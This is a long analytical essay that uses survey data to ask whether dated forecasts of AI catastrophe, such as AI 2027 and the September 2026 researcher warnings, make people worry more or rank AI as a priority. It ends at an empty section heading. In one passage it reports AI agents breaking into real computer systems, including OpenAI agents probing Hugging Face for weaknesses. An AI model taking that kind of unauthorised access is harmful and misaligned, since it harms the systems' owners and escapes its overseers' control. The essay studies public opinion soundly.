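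Studies that ask people about their own behaviour often find that false alarms have a weaker effect or none. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes and found little sign that earlier false alarms put people off evacuating. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the share was lower. The actual rate of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were more common said they were more likely to act.

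These results come from surveys of what people said they did or would do, so they don't fully contradict Simmons and Sutter, who counted deaths and injuries. People may overstate how careful they are, but counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The cry-wolf effect probably exists, but is weaker and less automatic than the fable suggests.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether people use forecasts better when there are fewer false alarms or when they are told the probability. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of freezing,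 they followed it more often and made better decisions.

False alarms could damage trust in AI forecasts more than trust in tornado warnings, though no experiment appears to have tested this. People in the southeastern United States know that tornadoes are real, and a warning that was false for their street may have been true for a town nearby. Taking shelter also takes little effort. By contrast, nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, every dated warning so far has either proved wrong or not yet come due, and pausing AI development would be expensive.

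### The climate deadline of 2030

Climate campaigners have already tried using a near date. In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. In the scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. *The Guardian* reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe.

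The 12 years were the time left to make deep cuts in emissions, but some people soon came to treat 2030 as the year of climate disaster. In January 2019, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, and she later mocked people who had taken the remark literally.

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) warned in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that a fixed deadline could encourage rash emergency measures and leave people cynical once it passed. The science does not describe a cliff edge in 2030, and they wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, told protesters that year that damage was already happening and every half degree mattered, with or without a 1.5 °C limit.

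In *Apocalypse Now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster.

Defenders of the 2030 deadline can fairly reply that warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people emit, so any temperature limit implies a limited budget, which runs out in a particular year at a given rate of emissions. A government with no deadline before 2050 can also leave all the hard work to its successors. Unlike a prophecy, the 2030 date came from calculations about emissions, and this simple number may have been the only part of a long technical report that most people ever heard.

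Both sides could be right, because a deadline for action differs from a forecast of disaster. The two are even easier to confuse with AI timelines. AI 2027 forecast when a technology would arrive, and TechCentral.ie called that forecast a deadline. With climate change, cutting emissions in 2031 still helps if they are too high in 2030, but an AI takeover might allow no second attempt. A deadline therefore makes more sense for AI than for climate change, but there is nothing like a carbon budget from which to calculate the year.

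### Whether to name a year

Writers have two good reasons to lead their warnings with a date. Weak reasoning is easier to spot in a concrete story than in a vague one, and people who believe superintelligence may arrive in 2027 would mislead the public by keeping that to themselves. Lifland and colleagues now call for an urgent pause in frontier AI development, which would make little sense if they didn't say how soon they expect the danger. But the date can become the whole message, as it did in the headlines of January 2026.

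In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) warn of human extinction but decline to name a year. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. This claim would be just as important if the date were 2045.

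That position gets some support from the first post on a new Substack by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She points out that people once needed strong evidence to claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. Now that even "long" timelines are fairly short, the case for preparing doesn't have to rest on the earliest date.

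A warning without a date can't be proved wrong when a year passes, which protects the people who gave it from looking foolish but makes it harder to test. For this reason, *Consider chilling out in 2028* favors dire predictions that are easier to falsify. People who hear no date will supply their own, which may be "two years" or "never".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the near dates. Their case is more careful than the common charge that short timelines are hype. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to change the world gradually over decades. Their best reason is the gap between what a system can do and what people do with it. Companies have to reorganise, workers learn and regulators approve, and none of this speeds up just because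 a model improves.

AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), a keynote talk at a machine learning conference, argues that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Lifland and colleagues forecast self-improving AI for 2027. So the disagreement is partly about whether a company could build a dangerous AI inside its own data centres before slow adoption mattered.

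People who hold any of these positions could still give a date together with its probability, as LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests they should. Readers who see "a 35–65% chance before 2028 if nobody slows it down" know in advance that the forecast could easily miss, though the phrase is clumsier than the headline on Croxton's article, in which experts say that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year".

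An earlier test is close, because Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Some of the company's statements sounded as if it thought this more likely than not. Redwood Research expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, although METR's report on Anthropic makes a clear failure less certain. If the prediction fails, the public will see a leading AI company miss its date several months before the end of 2027, the year in AI 2027's title.

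## Judging AI a threat to humanity and worrying about it

Someone can believe that AI may wipe out humanity by 2030, feel that 2030 is close, and still not worry much about it. According to premise 4, people worry more about a danger as it feels nearer, so this should be unusual. But most polls about AI measure how dangerous people think it is, not how much they worry about it.

### Everyday worry in 2023

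In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It asked separately how worried people were about AI and how much risk they thought it posed, partly because it was unsure what answers to an existing YouGov question meant. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person might answer "very concerned" because extinction seems likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because thinking about it makes them anxious.

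Many people who said they were concerned may just have meant that extinction seemed likely. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely, close to the 46% who were concerned. But the two groups may not have been the same people.

Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on their own life and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including job loss, so the share who regularly worried about extinction was presumably smaller.

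In a separate question, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Even if all of them were among the 28% who worried about AI, that leaves 19 percentage points, so at least two thirds of those who worried did not think this likely. They must have been worried about something else, or about extinction at a later date.

The strongest predictor of worry about AI was expecting it to do more harm than good. Expecting extinction within 50 years was a weaker predictor, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people was weaker still. Rethink Priorities suggests that harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on them more because they feel able to do something about them. Another possible explanation it gives is that people's answers about whether AI will do more harm than good reflect everything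 they dislike about AI, including the risk of extinction.

Timelines forecast capabilities, so it matters that worry is only weakly linked to expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. About two thirds of Americans already thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Few of them can have worried about it much, because few people worried about AI at all.

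Rethink Priorities did not compare worry about AI with worry about other problems. Perhaps most people would also report little daily worry about nuclear war, which 42% chose as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 4% who chose AI. If so, people may worry little from day to day about most catastrophes, even one that could begin at any time.

The 2023 survey is also old, but a later one shows a similar gap between concern and fear. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, and 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When the same people picked words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and only 23% chose "scared". Most (61%) expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% said the same of their own life.

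Extinction also seems to trouble people less than smaller harms do. In that survey, 18% were very concerned about it. YouGov asked about 15 other possible results of AI, and the share who were very concerned ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of societal biases to 63% for deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio). People have seen deepfakes, so their high concern fits Weber's argument that experience makes people feel at risk more than descriptions do.

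### Extinction within ten years or fifty

When Rethink Priorities asked about extinction, 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. The next 50 years include the next ten, so anyone who answers consistently must give the longer period at least as high a probability. The higher figure therefore doesn't by itself show that people think the danger lies mostly in later decades.

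Suppose someone thinks the risk is the same every year. If P(10) is their probability of extinction within ten years, then

P(50) = 1 − (1 − P(10))⁵

With P(10) at 10%, P(50) is about 41%. This person might call 10% "slightly likely" and 41% "moderately likely". They would then count only towards the 22%, even though they think the coming decade is as dangerous as any later one.

The two figures show how few people expected a catastrophe soon. If everyone answered consistently, 13 of the 22 percentage points came from people who thought extinction was moderately likely within 50 years but not within ten. Yet in the same year, the typical American expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. Most people evidently did not think that superintelligence arriving soon would lead to extinction soon.

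YouGov's 44% came from a question with no time limit, so some people may have been thinking of the very distant future. The share who take extinction seriously seems to rise from 9% to 22% to 44% as the period gets longer. But part of the rise from 22% to 44% may come from the wording, because YouGov offered "somewhat likely" as an answer and Rethink Priorities offered "moderately likely".

Some respondents may have hidden their views. People who fear looking unhinged may still be honest about others, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans considered extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they believed this themselves. A few people could have kept quiet, or people could overestimate how many others expect extinction.

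A test of premise 4 using this survey would compare everyday worry in the 9% and the 13%. But people who expect extinction within ten years usually also think it more likely overall, so any extra worry could come from the higher probability rather than the nearer date.

### The same question from 2023 to 2026

Between April 2023 and April 2026, any fixed date for an AI catastrophe came three years closer, and many forecasters also moved their dates earlier. If a nearer date makes people more concerned, answers to YouGov's question about the end of the human race should have shown more concern.

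The share of concerned adults had slipped to 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for late 2024. By spring 2026 the share had returned almost exactly to its starting level.

| Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
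| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

More people were unsure in 2026 (18%) than in April 2023 (13%). Leaving them out gives 53% for 2023 and 55% for 2026, a difference well within the margin of error.

A defender of premise 4 could correctly reply that these are judgements of risk, not worry. They could also argue that people grew used to AI, and that this hid the effect of the approaching date. But familiarity doesn't obviously calm people. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so using AI may not be what made them concerned.

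### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. In posts on X, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected, Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", an unusually near date to give the public.

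Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within two hours that Coxon was right about what they believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Zeteo's copies of the posts, from 10 September, show 24.1 million views for Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply. X counts views, not people, and many viewers were presumably outside the United States. But the warning also reached people who don't use X. Fox Business covered it on 9 September, in McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN that evening. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction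 was a reasonable estimate.

Coxon and Hubinger did not give the same forecast. Coxon gave an early date but no probability, and was describing what other people believed. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period that runs to September 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, a 10% chance would imply only about a 3.4% chance by the end of 2029:

1 − 0.9^0.33 ≈ 0.034

A reader who combined the two posts could easily come away with "10% by 2030", which neither of them wrote.

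Several other current and former employees also posted, and some described an emotion. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, insisted that people in the industry were simply scared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development terrifying but declined to estimate the probability of extinction. These posts fit premise 4, since people at AI companies often expect transformative AI soon. But these employees also know the technology well and may think the danger more likely than most people do, so their fear may not come from expecting it soon.

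### Polls after the warnings

Over the following month, three pollsters asked about AI and the future of humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Public First survey for *Politico*. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll produced the highest figure.

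| Pollster | Fieldwork | People surveyed | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ipsos | Six days ending 5 October | Registered voters | Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |

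The difference between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure the effect of the warnings, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who thinks a threat is possible but that humanity will deal with it can be concerned about the threat without being concerned about extinction.

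Strong answers were less common. Thirty-eight percent told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 17% told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Many of that 17% probably meant something milder or had a very distant date in mind, since people who thought AI was almost certain to kill their children would presumably talk about little else.

Some of the worry is about people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

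In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from its March survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). It found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought it would do more good, about the same as in March. The near-extinction warnings, the resignation and weeks of news coverage had hardly changed what people expected from AI in their own lives.

This is probably the best available evidence about everyday worry. In 2023, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than beliefs about extinction did. If that still holds, the steady answers suggest that worry did not rise much between March and September. But this evidence is indirect, and people could worry more about humanity without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse.

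Worry may well have grown since 2023, when Rethink Priorities estimated that 31% of people expected AI to do more harm than good and 48% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac's result was roughly the reverse. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Rethink Priorities offered more answers, including that the harm and good would be equal.

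Other headlines described a sharp change. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. That is a view about policy, which people can hold without feeling worried. Ipsos also found that 57% of voters opposed letting AI choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025. Ipsos asked the same question both times, but it was not about extinction, and the two polls were more than a year apart.

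YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction itself. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The increase among liberals probably came before the warnings, although it looks like an effect of them. YouGov's website still presented a poll from 28–31 August as "this week's" when the article was already online, so the article dates from early September. YouGov must have collected the answers before publishing it, and the fieldwork could have overlapped with at most the first day or so of the warnings. Whatever raised concern among liberals was therefore most likely already doing so before Coxon resigned.

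### Why September can't isolate the date

Even a perfect pair of polls, with the same question on 7 September and 14 September, could not show that the date worried people. The warnings differed from ordinary news about AI in at least four other ways:

- **Authority.** They came from people who build AI or study its safety, some of them still working for the companies they were criticising.
- **Sacrifice.** Coxon had resigned, and people tend to believe a warning more when it costs the speaker something.
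- **A number.** "More than 10%" may have alarmed people who had assumed that experts put the risk near zero.
- **Recent events.** AI agents had been breaking into real computer systems. 蕃新聞 lists these intrusions among the causes of public concern, alongside the researchers' warnings.

The effect of the break-ins is especially hard to separate from that of the date. They gave people actual events to think about, not just a forecast. The day the *Politico* poll came out, The Express Tribune also ran a story about OpenAI agents that had probed another AI company, Hugging Face, for weaknesses. A reader who became frightened that week could have been reacting to the break-ins or to the date.

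In the Public First survey, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful. A near date is unlikely to frighten people who see the warnings as marketing.

An earlier warning had authoritative backers but gave no date. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In YouGov's polls, concern went from 46% in April, before the statement, to 43% in November.

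So a famous undated warning from insiders left no lasting increase in concern. If polls in 2027 find that concern stayed higher after September 2026, the date will be one possible reason. But the comparison is weak whatever those polls find, because nobody resigned over the 2023 statement or attached a probability to it, and a brief rise in concern that summer could have faded by November.

### Liberals, conservatives and the calendar

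The end of the decade is equally far away for everyone. If the passing of time alone made people more concerned, concern should have risen among liberals and conservatives alike. YouGov's figures give

(61 − 42) − (44 − 45) = 20

so concern rose by 20 percentage points more among liberals than among conservatives. Time that passed for both groups can't explain that difference. Nor is it likely to be noise. A subgroup of 300 people has a margin of error of about ±6 points, which would cover the small fall among conservatives but not a rise of 19 points.

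The partisan division seems fairly new. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

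After the warnings, the size of the partisan gap depended on the question. In the Public First survey, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The gap was wider in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

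President Trump has promoted AI development and dismissed warnings about extinction, so his supporters may discount such warnings and his opponents may take them more seriously. That would explain the split without reference to AI timelines. It can't be the whole explanation, because a majority of Trump's voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

Short timelines could still have contributed if liberals had become more likely than conservatives to expect advanced AI soon, or to think it would be dangerous. To check either idea, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect an AI catastrophe and how much they worry about it, then compare liberals and conservatives who gave the same date.

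Some evidence also suggests that politics affects whether people say they are "concerned" about AI more than whether they are afraid of it. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 58% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters said advances in AI made them feel "concerned", while 25% and 23% said "scared". The pattern is less clear by party, with 31% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans scared, and the subgroups are small. Still, people who tell a pollster they are concerned about AI may partly mean that the government should do more about it. Being scared is closer to what premise 4 is about.

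### An audience at Harvard

People can also raise their estimates of the danger without being given a date. On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a public event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no date for the catastrophe it predicts. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin challenged and questioned him for another 35, and then the audience asked questions.

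Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the question had no time limit. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people answered in wide ranges and the median moved up by just one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

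People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it may mean nothing. The As-If Machine stories about science funding also had more effect on newcomers to the topic.

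This audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The researchers, unlike the audience, were not asked to assume that AI companies would go unimpeded. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also helped write up the results.

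The more serious limit for premise 4 is what the survey measured. It covered probability, confidence and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, which 93% agreed with beforehand and 96% afterwards. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the danger felt close or whether anyone was worried, and they did not follow up to find out whether people had thought about it the following week.

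## Why AI stays low on lists of national problems

Nearly everyone in the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the survey covered only AI, so nobody had to rank it against other problems. Premise 5, that worry raises issue priority, is about that ranking, and AI ends up near the bottom when pollsters make people choose between problems.

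### Gallup's monthly question

Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The table shows the percentage of respondents who named each of several problems in 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

| Problem | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
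|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Cost of living | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advancement of computers or technology | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The September figure of 1% for technology isn't a new high, since Gallup (2026) also recorded 1% in December 2025. August and September were the first two consecutive months at 1% since at least November 2025, but numbers this small are very imprecise. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, and in a sample of that size, anything from about 6 to 17 people rounds to 1%, so one extra person can move a category up from "less than 0.5%". Allowing for sampling error, the true share in September was probably between 0.5% and 2%.

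The category is also a poor match for AI. It could include people who think phones are ruining childhood, in which case the 1% figure would overstate concern about AI. The figure could also be too low, because Gallup may count people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment. In September, 1% named technology, 1% named jobs and 5% gave answers that Gallup put under "other non-economic". Even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be 7%, about half the share who named the cost of living.

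Gallup's September poll began on 1 September, a week before the warnings that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, so some people probably answered before hearing them. In that poll, 1% of respondents named technology as a national problem, the same as in August. Rounding could hide a rise from 0.5% to 1.4%, but not a rise large enough to make AI a leading national issue.

### Other lists of priorities

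Other pollsters have found much the same with different questions. In July 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey that included 2,779 registered voters. Pew asked them which one issue they most wanted their local congressional candidates to discuss. Twenty-nine percent gave an economic answer, including 15% who said the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next at 9%, followed by immigration at 7% and health care at 5%. Pew listed every answer given by at least 4% of voters, and AI was not among them.

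This question may favour AI more than Gallup's does, because voters can ask candidates to discuss a problem that has not arrived yet. But their answers also depend on what they think politicians can or will do. When Pew asked all adults which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither, the highest share for any of the 12 policies listed. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Voters who don't associate AI with either party may be less likely to think of it as an election issue, however worried they are.

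AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll of 1,146 adults, let people name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year. AI did not make the top ten, where the lowest entry, taxes, had 13%. The environment got 12%, compared with about 1% in Gallup's poll. Much of that gap probably comes from allowing five answers, though the two questions also differ in other ways, such as AP-NORC's mention of problems facing the world.

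AI seems to rank higher when pollsters put it on a list. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a poll conducted before the midterm elections by Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm. AI had become more important to voters than guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, and had risen more over the past year than any other issue.

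The Blue Rose result is consistent with Gallup's, because AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues. In Gallup's September poll, 1% named technology, 1% the environment and 1% abortion, and fewer than 0.5% named guns. Both pollsters therefore put AI among the issues that few people treat as urgent, and AI ranked above guns and abortion partly because those had become low priorities too. AI's rise in the Blue Rose ranking over the past year is more interesting. Gallup's question could easily miss such a rise, because an issue can climb from 39th to 29th without becoming anybody's first answer.

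### How much the question format explains

Gallup's question produces low percentages for almost everything. Its table has about 50 categories, and the September answers added up to 133%, so the average category got less than 3%. Compared with that average, 1% for technology is low but not unusual.

A person can be very concerned about a dozen problems and still name only one or two when asked for the most important. Questions about concern measure whether a problem passes some threshold, not how it ranks against others. If every American put AI third, behind prices and bad government, everybody would be concerned about AI and almost nobody would name it.

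Two British polls on the causes of human extinction allow a rough comparison of answers with and without prompting. In 2023, YouGov asked people to pick up to three possible causes from a list, and about 17% picked AI or robots. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and an estimated 9% mentioned AI.

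The true effect of the list is larger than those numbers suggest. Most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked two causes, whereas nearly everyone wrote down three for Rethink Priorities. As a share of all the causes given, AI had roughly

17 / 2 = 8.5% with a list, and 9 / 3 = 3% without one

so the list almost tripled it. Climate change went the other way. It was on 38% of people's lists when YouGov offered it as an option, but 58% thought of it unaided. So people don't need a pollster to remind them of climate change, but many of them do need reminding of AI.

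Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once somebody mentions it but not think of it themselves, or that they may think of it but keep quiet because it sounds silly. Embarrassment should matter less now that AI researchers have said the same thing on television, so if it was the only reason in 2024, more people should name AI today. Nobody appears to have repeated the British question since then.

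The next table arranges the questions by how much they demand of the respondent.

| Poll | What people had to do | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Say whether they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Write down three likely causes of extinction | 9% |
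| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | Name the one issue candidates should talk about | Under 4% |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Name the country's most important problem | 1% (all technology) |

The countries and years differ, so comparisons between rows are rough. But the biggest drop in percentage points comes when people have to choose between AI and other dangers, even when AI is on the list. In the last two rows, AI also competes with everyday problems such as prices.

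Quinnipiac's 73% is also the wrong starting point for testing premise 5, because it measures something closer to judged risk than to worry. In 2023, fewer than 10% of Americans said they worried a lot about AI in their daily lives. If that is still true, and about one in ten of those people named AI to Gallup, that would produce Gallup's 1%. Worry may have grown since 2023, and no pollster has asked the same people both questions. Still, a large part of the gap between 73% and 1% may exist because many people who judge AI dangerous don't worry about it much, and premise 5 would not explain that part.

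### What the rival explanations predict

The same question format applies to every problem on Gallup's list, and 13% of respondents still named the cost of living in September. So the format can't explain why so few people name AI in particular. The explanations below predict different things about what people will say and do.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Time: AI isn't urgent yet | People who reject AI as a priority say "not yet", and dangers that have already begun rank higher |
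| Competition for worry | When people worry more about something else, they worry less about AI |
| Competition for attention | When something else fills the news, people mention AI less but worry about it as much as before |
| Content: extinction is a poor message | People respond more to AI's effects on jobs and children |

People may also doubt that a catastrophe will ever happen, or that AI will change their own lives much. A nearer date wouldn't remove either doubt.

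### People who said "not yet"

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifty-nine percent agreed and 26% disagreed. The organisation later asked a new sample of people who disagreed to explain why, and reported their answers in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

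Distance in time does not seem to be the main obstacle, because few of them said that AI was a problem for later. In Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 7.9% thought AI was not yet a threat but might become one, while 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

Multiplying by the 26% who disagreed gives a rough share of all American adults:

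- other priorities: 0.26 × 0.36 ≈ 9%
- AI won't cause extinction: 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 6%
- not yet a threat: 0.26 × 0.079 ≈ 2%

These figures combine two samples, so they are approximate. But even if "not yet" had been twice as common, it would have applied to only about 4% of adults.

Some of the 36% may also have had time in mind. People often gave "not yet" together with "other priorities", and someone who says climate change matters more may partly mean that it is already happening. Only people who disagreed with the statement gave explanations. The 59% who agreed are harder to explain, because they accepted AI as a global priority, yet hardly any Americans name it as a national one.

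People who expect an AI catastrophe have one good reason not to name AI, which is that Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today". Someone who is sure that AI will end the world in 2030 can truthfully name food prices as today's biggest problem. If people take "today" literally, moving their forecast from 2050 to 2030 should not change their answer, since both years are in the future.

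### Dangers that have already arrived

If AI ranked low mainly because it lies in the future, climate change should rank clearly higher, since its effects have begun and many Americans think it is already harming people. It doesn't in Gallup's poll, where the environment category, which includes both climate change and pollution, got 1% in every month from April to September 2026.

When AP-NORC let people give five answers, many more named the environment than AI, so climate change may be a common second or third concern that Gallup's question misses. But the share naming the environment still fell from 21% in December 2024 to 12% a year later. Climate change was no further away by then, and AP-NORC found that more people were naming health care and their personal finances instead. The drop fits competition from other concerns better than it fits distance in time.

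Party differences complicate the comparison with climate change. In the same poll, 22% of Democrats but only 5% of Republicans named the environment, so a low national figure can hide a group that considers the issue important. Climate change also differs from AI because its worst effects are decades away. A defender of short timelines could argue that people treat climate change as a slow problem that is partly here, and that a forecast of extinction by 2030 would alarm them far more.

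Nuclear war and pandemics don't have that difficulty, since either could start this year. In the British survey, 42% named, without prompting, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction among the most likely causes of extinction, and 37% named pandemics. Yet when Gallup asked Americans about national problems in September 2026, only 2% named war in general or the fear of war, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases. Another 7% named the war in the Middle East, which was already being fought.

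People seem to leave large catastrophes off their lists of national problems even when the catastrophe has no predicted date and could happen tomorrow. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI would rise to the top of those lists if people believed it was close.

### The finite pool of worry

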